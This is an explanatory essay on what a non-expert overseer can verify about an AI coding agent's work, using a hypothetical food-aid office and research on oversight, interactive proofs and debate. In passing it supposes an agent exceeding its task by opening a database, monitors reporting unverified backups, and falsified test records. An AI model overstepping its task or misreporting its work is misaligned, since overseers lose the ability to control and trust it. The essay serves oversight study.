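# What a non-expert overseer of a technical AI system can verify

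## What is non-expert oversight, and who takes part in it?

Non-expert oversight of an AI system is human oversight by someone who lacks the knowledge to judge the technical work in question, whatever else they know. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does or its effects. Some laws require it, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems. The overseer is usually a domain expert or someone trained to spot AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). A domain expert such as a doctor or a caseworker may not know how the system works inside, in which case their oversight is non-expert.

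The system is the AI model or agent under supervision. The operator is the technically competent person who runs it and proposes what it should do. The overseer is the person who may query or block the operator or the system. A query is any request for information, evidence or a test. A block is a refusal or stop that prevents an action until someone lifts it.

Research on company boards makes a similar distinction between asking and stopping. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws on it to describe control as the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight in the narrow sense as watching what others do without doing it oneself. On that reading, a block is a form of control and a query is a form of oversight. Many writers on AI use "oversight" for both, but the difference matters because queries alone stop nothing, and Manheim and Homewood point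 out that any oversight meant to prevent a failure ultimately needs control behind it. An overseer can also block without asking anything first, but then whether she is right is more or less a matter of luck.

Non-expert oversight occurs in several settings. American states increasingly use AI to manage safety-net programmes, and advocates warn in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that there is little evidence of safeguards. Lay people supervise AI agents that handle their email, purchases and personal data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 such people. Company directors question and overrule executives whose technical work they may be unable to follow. Government officials monitor AI companies from outside, as will the unit described in StateScoop's *New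 York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who monitor an AI company from within.

Not everyone who uses an AI system oversees it. For example, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, regards patients who talk to a mental-health chatbot as users, not oversight personnel. Someone who receives an agent's requests for permission is a borderline case, because she is a user who can also ask questions and refuse requests.

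### The benefits office

In a hypothetical office that decides who qualifies for food aid, software applies the eligibility rules, and an engineer runs an AI agent that rewrites the software when the rules change. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which a model proposes an action, a surrounding program carries it out with tools and returns the result, and the model continues until the task ends. The engineer is the operator, the agent is the system, and the overseer is the casework manager, who cannot read code. She can question the engineer or the agent and see the logs, which record what the agent did. She can also refuse the release, the step that puts a new version of the software into use on real applications.

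The office is imaginary, but real state agencies do this kind of work. StateScoop has reported that state eligibility systems translate federal, state and local policy into code and lead caseworkers through mandatory steps. In Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code*, one state practitioner described updating the code in older systems as "a scramble". A policy team, a technology team or an outside vendor often does the updating, which makes errors and inconsistencies more likely. Researchers at Georgetown University have tried using language models to translate benefits policy into code. Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* concludes that humans must review what the models produce.

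Mistakes in such software are expensive for the state and far worse for applicants. In the federal food-aid programme SNAP, error rates above 6% trigger corrective action and possible financial penalties. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to catch payment errors before benefits go out. MiDAS, an earlier automated system that Michigan used to look for fraud in unemployment claims, shows how serious the harm can be. Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the state charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation within two years of the rollout and demanded roughly five times what they had received in benefits. The state's Auditor General reviewed 22,000 cases that carried a fraud finding and found no fraud in 93% of them.

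The manager approves the release, not each edit the agent makes. This follows a view now common among safety researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long, complex series of them. It recommends human decisions at set points instead, with more scrutiny for actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse. A release meets most of these criteria, because even if an office reinstalls last month's software, it cannot easily undo a month of wrongly refused food aid.

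### Who is the expert?

Suppose the agent, while adapting the software to a new rule, drops the deduction for medical costs from the budgets of households with a disabled member. The program runs without errors, and the engineer, who has never worked a case, sees nothing wrong. The manager would notice on the first sample case she tried, because the benefit is too low. Suppose instead that the agent calculates benefits correctly but leaves applicants' records open to anyone on the office network. Every sample case comes out right, so the manager has no reason to object.

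Expertise depends on the question. The manager knows benefits law better than the engineer does and is an expert on the code's results, but not on the code itself, so neither could do the other's checking.

Ferris and Bonilla document a real case with much the same split. A woman without formal software training used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, with scheduling, payroll and note-taking support, which she could not have written herself. They call her the operator because no engineer worked between her and the agents. She could try out a page in staging, a private copy of the platform, and judge whether it behaved as she wanted, but she could not see whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished. She left the coding and much of the technical review to agents but kept the release decision for herself. The clearest failures of checking were in the parts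 she could not see, where several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened without establishing that a usable backup existed. The case covers one person and one platform, and she helped design the arrangement she described in interviews, though Ferris and Bonilla compared her account with six months of project records where they could.

The operator's expertise has limits as well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed software developers, and 140 of 202 agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Only 41 of 203 reported logging or auditing what their agents did, and the manager's right to see the logs is of little use if nobody keeps them. An engineer who answers her query may therefore be repeating what the agent reported about code he has not read in full.

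Even domain experts may check an AI's results poorly when there are too many to review. Faas and colleagues gave people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded student tests, with 41 answers to each of two exercises. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to select what to check, for instance by concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops recorded how people experienced the task, so they do not show which approach catches the most errors. The manager, with a caseload in the thousands, has the same problem of volume.

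### Layers of oversight

A manager who refuses releases is one part of an office's defences. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of how the parts fit together. The framework grew out of the same seminar and covers fields from hiring to air traffic control. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that somebody assigns the role, trains the person and gives her a place in the organisation. Oversight succeeds if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

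The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people who work with it and the rules they work under. In the benefits office, it includes the agent, the engineer and the software they are changing. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor the task layer and intervene in it, along with their tools and rules. People belong to a layer by role, so one person can be in both, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrules its mistakes.

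Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer by what people watch and when they can act. The benefits office might fill the roles like this:

| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The casework manager | Each new version and its decisions on sample cases | Refuse the release |
| Systemic | An analyst in the IT department | Approvals, denials and errors over weeks or months | Have the software corrected or redesigned |
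| Compliance | A compliance officer | Whether decisions meet federal and state rules | Demand changes or suspend the software |

The manager does not fit her row exactly, since Gaube and colleagues have continuous monitoring in mind and a release comes up only once per version. The division is still useful because some faults show up in only one layer. A manager with 30 sample cases could easily miss a rule that wrongly refuses one applicant in 200, but the error could stand out in a quarter's figures. Having several layers also creates a risk that responsibility falls between two designated overseers, as the team found when it applied the framework to a hiring system and wrote down the roles. In the benefits office, the engineer and the manager might each assume that the other has checked the new version.

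What an office can expect of its overseer depends on whether it wants handover, error detection or synergy, each more demanding than the last. Handover means that a human takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The manager can do this for the casework by sending applications back to her staff to decide by hand, but she cannot take over the programming. Error detection means identifying inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it, which she can do for wrong benefit amounts but not for an open database. Synergy means stepping in when the system is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right, often enough that human and AI together do better than either alone. An overseer who blocks every release does not meet this last standard, because delaying a correction to the rules also leaves people without money.

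### What a non-expert lacks

Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation, including which risks are present and which action would reduce them. She needs self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or boredom can destroy. She also needs fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk. On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and a level that suffices in one setting may fall short in another.

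The manager's lack of expertise doesn't affect her self-control or her intentions, though either can fail for other reasons. An overseer who also has to meet a release deadline has a conflict of roles, and Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may avoid overriding a system when they would have to file a report explaining why. The manager has causal power only if she can refuse the release and her refusal holds. If the engineer can release the software anyway, or the manager's director routinely overrules her, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a choice that only seems to influence the system, such as a broken stop button or an objection that everyone ignores by default.

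She lacks part of the epistemic access. Gaube and colleagues break successful monitoring into having the right information, noticing the relevant signs in it and interpreting them correctly. She has the logs, but a line showing that the agent changed the permissions on a database means nothing to her, so she neither notices it nor knows that it calls for a block. This gap weakens her causal power in practice, because a block does good only when she knows when to use it. It also makes responsibility less clear. An overseer who signs off on work she cannot judge may become the scapegoat when it fails, a danger that Gaube and colleagues take seriously. The conditions also seem to be linked in people's minds. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a simulated drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between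 themselves and the crash. These feelings don't show how well anyone performed the task.

Whether the gap disqualifies her depends on how much an overseer needs to know, and researchers disagree about that. Manheim and Homewood think an overseer generally has to understand the system's inputs and outputs, its design and components, how the parts interact, and how the whole responds to change. The manager understands the inputs and outputs but little else, and the same would be true of most company directors. Sterz and colleagues require only that she know enough to achieve her objectives, even if she is ignorant about parts of the situation, but they don't specify how much is enough in a given context. Their standard is more plausible for a case like hers, provided that somebody else checks what she cannot see.

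Manheim and Homewood accept that tools can also supply some of the understanding an overseer needs. Their example is the speedometer, which measures speed better than a driver's senses do. Software has few such tools for non-programmers. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) says that the usual evidence that code works, such as unit tests (small automatic checks on single pieces of a program), may not suit the user's expertise, and proposes that agents produce evidence fitted to the person who has to judge it. For the casework manager, that might be a list of every past application that the new version would decide differently, with the old and new amounts side by side.

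## What can an overseer check without understanding the system?

A list of applications that the new version would decide differently helps the casework manager because it replaces a claim about code with claims about benefit amounts, which she can judge. In *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople can decide whom to trust, Goldman (2001) calls a statement esoteric for someone who lacks the expertise to tell whether it is true, and exoteric for someone who can tell. An esoteric statement can become exoteric. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will know. A non-expert overseer therefore looks for something exoteric that would be different if the esoteric claim were false.

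Verifying a claim means establishing it with a check that would probably have failed if the claim were false. A false pass occurs when a false claim passes a check. If a manager asks an engineer whether a release is ready and he says yes, she has verified very little, because he would probably say yes either way. If she calculates ten benefit amounts by hand and they match the software's figures, she has evidence against a widespread error in the calculation, because such an error would probably have caused a mismatch.

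### Records and permissions

Procedure is often the easiest thing to check. The manager may be unable to judge whether a security test is any good, but she can find out whether somebody ran it, when, with what result and on which version. The version matters because an agent may change the code after the tests have passed. A good test record includes a fingerprint of the software, which is a short code calculated from the files that changes whenever they do. If the fingerprint on the test report matches the one on the release, the test covered the version that applicants will use. She can't rely on this comparison if the engineer or the agent can edit the record.

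Canada's Phoenix pay system, though conventional software rather than AI, shows how much an overseer might learn without understanding the system. It went live in 2016 for 101 federal departments and agencies. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the department in charge had identified 984 functions needed at launch. The auditors reviewed 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed the department's own tests, and nobody had retested them. The department never tested the whole system, and it cancelled the pilot that would have tried the final version in one department. In one pay run in April 2017, about 51% of employees had errors in their pay.

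Someone with the list of functions and the test records could have found most of these gaps without reading any code. But Auditor General Michael Ferguson said that the deputy minister, the department's most senior official, received no independent information showing that Phoenix was not ready (ITBusiness.ca, *Auditor general calls Phoenix pay system rollout an ‘incomprehensible failure’*). An overseer who sees only what the project's managers choose to pass on cannot check much, even when the checks are simple.

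An overseer can check permissions in the same way. An agent overreaches when it does something beyond its task, such as changing who can open a database when the task was to update a deduction. If the office had written down in advance which files and systems the agent may change for this release, the manager could read a log entry about database permissions and see that the database was not on the list. She does not need to understand database security to ask why the agent changed it. But a list that allows "any change needed to complete the update" would permit almost anything, and even a strict list does not catch actions that are harmless individually but harmful in combination.

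### Results and independent records

The manager's best checks concern results, because she is the expert on those. Goldman points out that people who don't know how to repair an air-conditioning system can still see whether a repair has worked. Similarly, the manager can catch the dropped deduction by calculating a sample case by hand. She should choose the sample households herself, and only after the engineer has settled on a final version. Otherwise the engineer or the agent could make the sample come out right without fixing anything else.

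She can also compare the software's output with records that somebody else keeps. The office could run the new version on last month's applications and compare the total with what the bank paid out. If the new rule applies only to households with a disabled member but the total for other households has also changed, she has found something to ask about, even if she can't explain it.

Such comparisons depend on the two records being independent. Goldman explains why, in an argument about experts that holds equally for records and logs. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the support. If X and Y both affirm a claim H, their combined support is

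P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

where P(X | H) is the probability that X affirms H if H is true. When Y simply repeats X, the second fraction equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Y need not even repeat X every time. As long as Y is just as likely to follow X into a falsehood as into a truth, the second fraction is still 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent reports that all deductions are correct in 90% of cases where they are and 30% of cases where they are not. Its report is then three times as likely when the deductions are correct as when they are not, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the engineer only passes the report on, the ratio stays at 3, however often he repeats it. If he runs his own tests, and then agrees with the agent 95% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, the combined ratio rises to about 14. So it is better for the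 office to ask the engineer whether he checked the deductions himself, and how, than to ask whether he agrees.

### Certificates from an outside checker

The manager cannot check some claims herself, but a tool or person she has reason to trust can. A proof assistant, for example, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. If the engineer or the agent supplies a proof that the software always has a certain property, she has to confirm that a genuine copy of the proof assistant accepted it and that it applies to the final version of the software, but she does not have to follow the proof herself. Unlike a sample, a proof also covers every possible household.

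The difficulty is that a valid proof can establish the wrong property. Suppose the office wants assurance that the software handles medical costs properly, and the engineer proves that no household's benefit ever falls when its medical costs rise and nothing else changes. The property sounds right, and the checker accepts the proof. But software that ignores medical costs also has this property, because changing those costs never changes the benefit. The proof can therefore be valid even if the software omits the medical deduction. The manager might notice this if someone translated the property into plain English, but then she would have to trust the translation.

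Certificates from people have similar limits. A security firm could tell her that outsiders cannot open applicants' files. She and the engineer may be unable to confirm this themselves, but she can check which version the firm examined, what it agreed to examine and who paid for the work.

### The operator's record, interests and standing

When the manager can't check something directly, she can still look for evidence about the engineer. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, others' assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. The manager normally hears from one engineer, so she would have to bring in a second to use the full list.

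It is hard for a non-expert overseer to judge experts' arguments directly because so many of the premises require specialist knowledge. Goldman suggests looking at how the experts handle objections instead. If one answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first has more expertise, although Goldman warns that speed and polish can come from coaching. Agreement and credentials are easier to look up, but their value as evidence depends on the sources being independent. If three engineers all rely on the same agent's test summary, they count as one source.

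An expert's interests are often easy to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The manager might ask whether the engineer's bonus depends on the release date, or whether the vendor gets paid on delivery. Such an interest does not show that the engineer is wrong, but it is a good reason to want a check that does not rely on his word.

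Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, since claims that a novice can't check when an expert makes them often become checkable later. He concedes that a juror can't collect such records, but an office can. Before each release, the manager could write down the engineer's predictions, such as "no household outside the new rule will see a change", and check them three months later. After a dozen releases she would know quite well how far to trust him on benefit amounts. She would know less about his security work, because a database can be left exposed for years before anyone notices. The agent's past record is a less lasting guide than the engineer's, since replacing the underlying model may change how the agent performs.

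*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is less optimistic than Goldman. It agrees that novices have little prospect of settling an expert dispute on its merits, but also questions whether novices who start out unsure can reliably reach a better-justified judgement at all when experts conflict. Unlike Goldman's novice, the manager can see repeated results from the same people and can refuse the release until somebody produces another kind of evidence. But those repeated results are evidence about the engineer rather than this particular release, and even careful engineers make mistakes.

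### What these checks miss

A complete set of test records shows that the tests passed, but doesn't show whether they covered everything they should have. If no test tries to open an applicant's file from another computer on the network, the open database will pass every test. The manager can check the coverage of the benefits rules by listing them herself from the policy manual and asking for a test of each. She cannot write a similar list for security, so someone else has to write it.

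Omissions are harder to see than failures, because a missing function produces no failed test. When IBM priced Phoenix at $274 million against an approved budget of $155 million, the executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions to fit the budget, including the processing of requests for retroactive pay. If the remaining functions had passed every test, an overseer who saw only the test records would have had no reason to object. The auditors could identify the missing functions because they had a list of what the software was supposed to do. An overseer needs such a list too, preferably one written before anyone had a reason to shorten it.

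Small random samples usually miss rare failures. If a rule wrongly refuses one applicant in 200, the manager has about an 86% chance of missing the error when she checks 30 random cases. She would need to check about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. She can do better by choosing cases the change is likely to affect, such as households with unusual medical costs, but only if she has some idea where the fault might be.

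An overseer also can't easily check whether a stated reason was the real one. Suppose an engineer says he skipped the full test because the change was small. She can find out whether the change was small, but not whether he skipped the test for that reason or because he was running late. AI systems raise the same problem, since a model's explanation can sound plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. However, she may not need to know the real reason, because the claim may be safe to accept if the content of the explanation holds up when checked.

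### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists have studied this possibility since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. In these proofs, a powerful but possibly dishonest prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions, chosen partly at random, and uses the answers to decide whether to accept the statement.

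In a common illustration, a man tells his colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can always answer correctly. If they don't, he can only guess, and has a 50% chance of being right each time. A liar has less than one chance in a thousand of answering correctly ten times in a row, so ten correct answers let her verify a difference she can't see.

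The example shows the two properties that define an interactive proof. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that no prover, however clever, can convince her of a false one except with small probability. In theory, a verifier with limited time can use this method to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take far longer than she has.

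Randomness can also make an ordinary check faster. An overseer can confirm that a machine has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly by repeating the whole multiplication, but Freivalds' check takes less work. The overseer multiplies the original tables and the claimed answer by the same random column of zeros and ones, then sees whether the results agree. A wrong answer passes at most half the time, so it passes five independent checks at most one time in 32.

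### When the verifier makes mistakes

The classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for mistakes by the verifier, who is a person with limited time, attention and expertise, while the prover is a language model. The set-up resembles what researchers call consultancy, in which a single expert, who may be arguing for a wrong answer, advises a less informed judge.

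Other formal work gives people a different role. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does without the second, opposing expert used in debate, and its verifier is an algorithm that occasionally asks a human for a judgement. According to Zhang and colleagues, this approach treats the human's answers as correct by definition. That would be a strange assumption to make about a non-expert.

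Their own model needs two numbers for each check. The first, q, is the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the human carries out correctly. The second, c, is the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim is therefore caught with probability at least c(1 − q). In the worst case, every check that she gets wrong passes, so the probability of a false pass is at most

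1 − c(1 − q)

The verifier then keeps a running score of the evidence, starting at 1. Each time the claim passes a check, she divides the score by this bound, which makes it larger. If the claim fails a check, she rejects it. She accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk she will take of accepting a false claim. For a 5% risk, the score must reach 20. If she runs out of time first, she rejects the claim by default.

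The rule works because the score cannot rise on average when the claim is false. Suppose the bound is 0.8. A pass raises the score from 1 to 1.25, but it happens at most 80% of the time, and otherwise the score drops to zero. The average afterwards is therefore at most 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The verifier is like a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair or unfavourable games. He has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 dollars, because with a higher chance he would make money on average.

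The limit on false acceptance holds even if the prover lies, changes tactics after each question or studies the verifier's habits, provided that q and c hold for every tactic. The verifier can look at the score after every check and stop as soon as the score reaches the threshold, without increasing the risk of false acceptance.

### Twenty test records

Suppose the engineer claims that 20 required tests were run on the final version and passed. The manager can check a test's record by comparing its fingerprint with the release's and confirming that the test passed. She checks a record correctly at least 95% of the time (c = 0.95) and accepts a 5% risk of approving a false claim (δ = 0.05).

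If the claim is false, at least one of the 20 records is false, so an overseer who draws one at random picks a true record at most 95% of the time (q = 0.95). The false-pass bound is 1 − 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.9525. Each pass multiplies the score by about 1.05, so she needs 62 passes to raise it from 1 to 20.

That is a lot of work for a list of 20 records, and checking each record once is better for a list this short. Because she puts each record back before drawing again, some come up repeatedly and others not at all. A single false record has a 36% chance of not coming up in 20 draws. If she goes through the list once instead, her 20 checks are certain to include the false record, and she fails to spot it at most 5% of the time.

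Checking records at random takes few draws when a false claim would mean that many records are wrong. Suppose that, if the claim is false, at least 30% of the records are wrong, perhaps because the agent changed the code late and nobody repeated six of the tests. Then q = 0.7, the bound is 0.715, and nine passes are enough. But the overseer needs a reason to believe that at least 30% would be wrong. That may be a fair assumption about careless work, but someone who wants to hide one failed test will falsify only one record.

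The manager may also reject true claims, since an honest engineer might send the wrong file or misread the correct one. Suppose that 98% of honest answers are truthful and complete enough to pass a correct check. The chance that a true claim passes one check is then at least 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%. The chance that it passes nine checks is at least about 53%.

| Procedure | Passes needed | Chance of accepting a false claim | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
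|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws, one false record | 62 | At most 5% | About 1% |
| Every record once | 20 | At most 5% | About 24% |
| Random draws, 30% of records false | 9 | At most 5% | About 53% |

The last column is pessimistic because the calculation counts every mistake by the manager as rejecting a true claim. If she mostly errs by overlooking problems, she will approve far more good releases than the table guarantees. Even so, adding checks for safety can also cause more good releases to be rejected. Making each check easier helps more. If a tool that displayed the two fingerprints side by side raised her accuracy to 99%, and better record-keeping did the same for the engineer's, nine passes would still be enough and the guarantee would rise from 53% to 83%.

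### Where the numbers come from

Zhang and colleagues take q and c as given, but justifying them is most of the practical difficulty. A value for q can come from the structure of the task. In their main example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts. She lists every requirement before the conversation begins and draws from the list at random, so the model's answers cannot influence what she checks. In the benefits office, the list of 20 tests has to be complete, and neither the engineer nor the agent can have the ability to alter the records. Even then, the guarantee covers only the claim that the tests were run and passed, and the software could still be unsafe.

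Zhang and colleagues let the manager follow up an odd answer, provided she reserves a fixed share of checks for random draws, but her follow-up questions add no guaranteed evidence. If she used half her checks on whatever looked suspicious, she would need 125 passes instead of 62 to reach the threshold with one false record. Longer lists also require more passes, and a schedule with 100 requirements needs 332 even if every draw is random and the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time.

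The value of c is harder to justify. It must hold for every answer the prover might give, including a truthful one laid out so confusingly that the manager misreads it. An average success rate from a training exercise would not establish that. The value must also hold from the first check of the day to the last. Zhang and colleagues model how accuracy might depend on effort, expertise and the difficulty of each check. In one example, five rounds of Freivalds' check meet a 5% limit on false acceptance, while a single full multiplication with the same total effort narrowly misses it. But the full multiplication also meets the limit if it is only half as demanding as they assume.

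The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If the manager rejects a release and the engineer submits a corrected one, the new review has its own 5% risk. Over five reviews of false claims, the chance of accepting at least one could reach 23%. An office that lets people resubmit until something passes would need a stricter threshold, or at least a record of how many attempts each release took.

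Nobody has yet shown that people can carry out such checks reliably enough. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with language models instead of people. One model defended answers to difficult questions and another challenged them, without following the prescribed checks or the scoring rule. On 198 science questions, the challenger accepted 6% of deliberately wrong answers, and 9% when the defender was also told that it faced a smaller model and should be convincing. On a harder exam, where the same defender gave its own answers, the challenger accepted 32% of the false answers unchanged and only 25% of the true ones. One explanation that Zhang and colleagues consider is that the challenger questioned only the claims it partly understood.

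## Does questioning the operator or the AI bring out errors?

The casework manager can question the engineer about a release, but she is checking his own work. His answers will probably repeat any honest mistake he has made, and if he is hiding something, he will choose answers that keep it hidden. Questioning the agent instead has the same problem, because the agent wrote the code. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is the usual position once an AI is in use, when one person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

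Experimenters call it consultancy when an overseer questions a single expert, and they often compare it with debate, which adds an opposing expert. The comparison gives some idea of how much the overseer gains from questioning an expert and how much from hearing that expert contradicted.

### How consultancy and debate work

In a consultancy experiment, a judge chooses between two possible answers to a question, one of them correct. She usually gives her own answer first. The researchers then assign an expert, nowadays usually an AI model, to argue for one of the answers, and in half the sessions it is the wrong one. The judge reads the argument, asks questions, reads the replies and answers again. If she always believes the expert, she will be right half the time, so to do better than chance she has to tell good advice from bad.

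Debate adds a second expert, who argues for the other answer. Both make their case, and each can attack what the other has said over a few more rounds before the judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, at least when the opponent is as capable as the liar. For example, if an engineer claims that every required test passed, the opponent needs to produce only one that failed.

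In a variant called open consultancy, the expert argues for whichever answer he prefers. This is closer to how an honest engineer behaves, and such an engineer is right much more than half the time. A judge who always defers to the expert is right as often as he is, so questioning him helps only if it makes her right more often than that.

### What the experts could see and the judge could not

The early successes of debate came from experiments in which the experts had information that the judge lacked. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) asked questions about a long text that only the experts could read, and in both studies judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that, as a result, more capable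 consultants made the judges less accurate.

Debate helped less when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic, and found that under this condition debate did not consistently beat simply asking the judge for an answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that part of the earlier gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. A debater could quote the passage that settled the question, which helps a judge who has never seen the text much more than one who can read it.

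The benefits office fits neither case neatly, because the manager is allowed to see the code but can't read it. She would learn almost nothing from a quoted line. A second engineer could still do for her what the debaters did for their judges, if he points to something she understands. If he says the new version dropped the medical deduction and names a household whose benefit fell as a result, she can work out the correct amount herself.

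### Debate on unfamiliar technical topics

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran the closest recent test of a non-expert's position. They collected 507 judgements from people without expertise in the subjects, ten scientific and technological developments such as 3D-printed organs, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Each topic had ten specific questions. One asked whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market, or paid for exploratory research and then abandoned the idea as unviable. The first answer is correct.

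Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example about whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then answered a specific question and said how confident they were. The debate group read an exchange between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The consultancy group questioned a single copy over three rounds. Everyone then answered again. Each person took part in only one session, so nobody could learn from an earlier one.

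| Set-up | Who answered | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After a debate, 19 of the 92 people changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. After a consultancy, 16 of 80 changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. People in the consultancy group could ask questions, while those in the debate group could only read, so the improvement after debate came from the opposing argument and not from skill in questioning. Consultancy did not improve people's answers, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with a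 rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

The debate and consultancy groups differed at the start, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Carro and colleagues wanted roughly half the participants in each group to believe the true general statement, so that they could count both corrections and harmful changes. They sometimes removed people at random from the larger side to get there. This did not balance the answers to the specific questions. In the debate group, people who began with the false general belief answered only 20% of the specific questions correctly, and those who began with the true belief answered only 62% correctly. The consultancy group also had a larger share of people with the true belief (48 of 80, compared with 47 of 92 in the debate group).

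The final scores of the two groups are therefore weaker evidence than the gain within the debate group. Chance could easily produce the gap of about nine points between groups this small. A low starting score leaves more room to improve, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Since 54 of the 92 people began with a wrong answer, about 13 or 14 of the 23 people who changed their minds would have corrected a mistake if they had switched at random, instead of the 19 who did.

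After the debate, judges were still wrong 42% of the time, on questions where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Those who began with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44% correct. Confidence helps somewhat to tell good judgements from bad. In a larger pool that included people from the group discussions, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more after the debate were right 75% of the time. But they made up little more than a quarter of the pool, and an overseer with that error rate still needs another check even when she feels nearly certain.

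It is unclear whether people learned something they could use on other questions. Some participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic, and 58.4% of their answers were correct. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carried over, because the main debate group scored a similar 57.6%. However, 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the true difference between the two groups could plausibly be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. A good debate about the medical deduction therefore may not prepare the manager to judge a claim about the housing deduction.

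Voting produced the highest scores. Carro and colleagues put people who had already judged the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes, either equally or weighted by confidence. Discussion did not improve accuracy. Among 127 people who read a debate and then talked about it in small groups, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. An office could easily try voting by having three caseworkers read the same exchange and write down their verdicts before they speak to each other.

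The questions in the study were simpler than most decisions about software, since each had two short answers and needed no long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, from sources such as NASA, without having experts in each field check them. It would be a mistake to use a cheaper AI as the judge based on these results. Among AI judges with no assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to under 48%.

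### A wrong adviser can mislead a judge who was right

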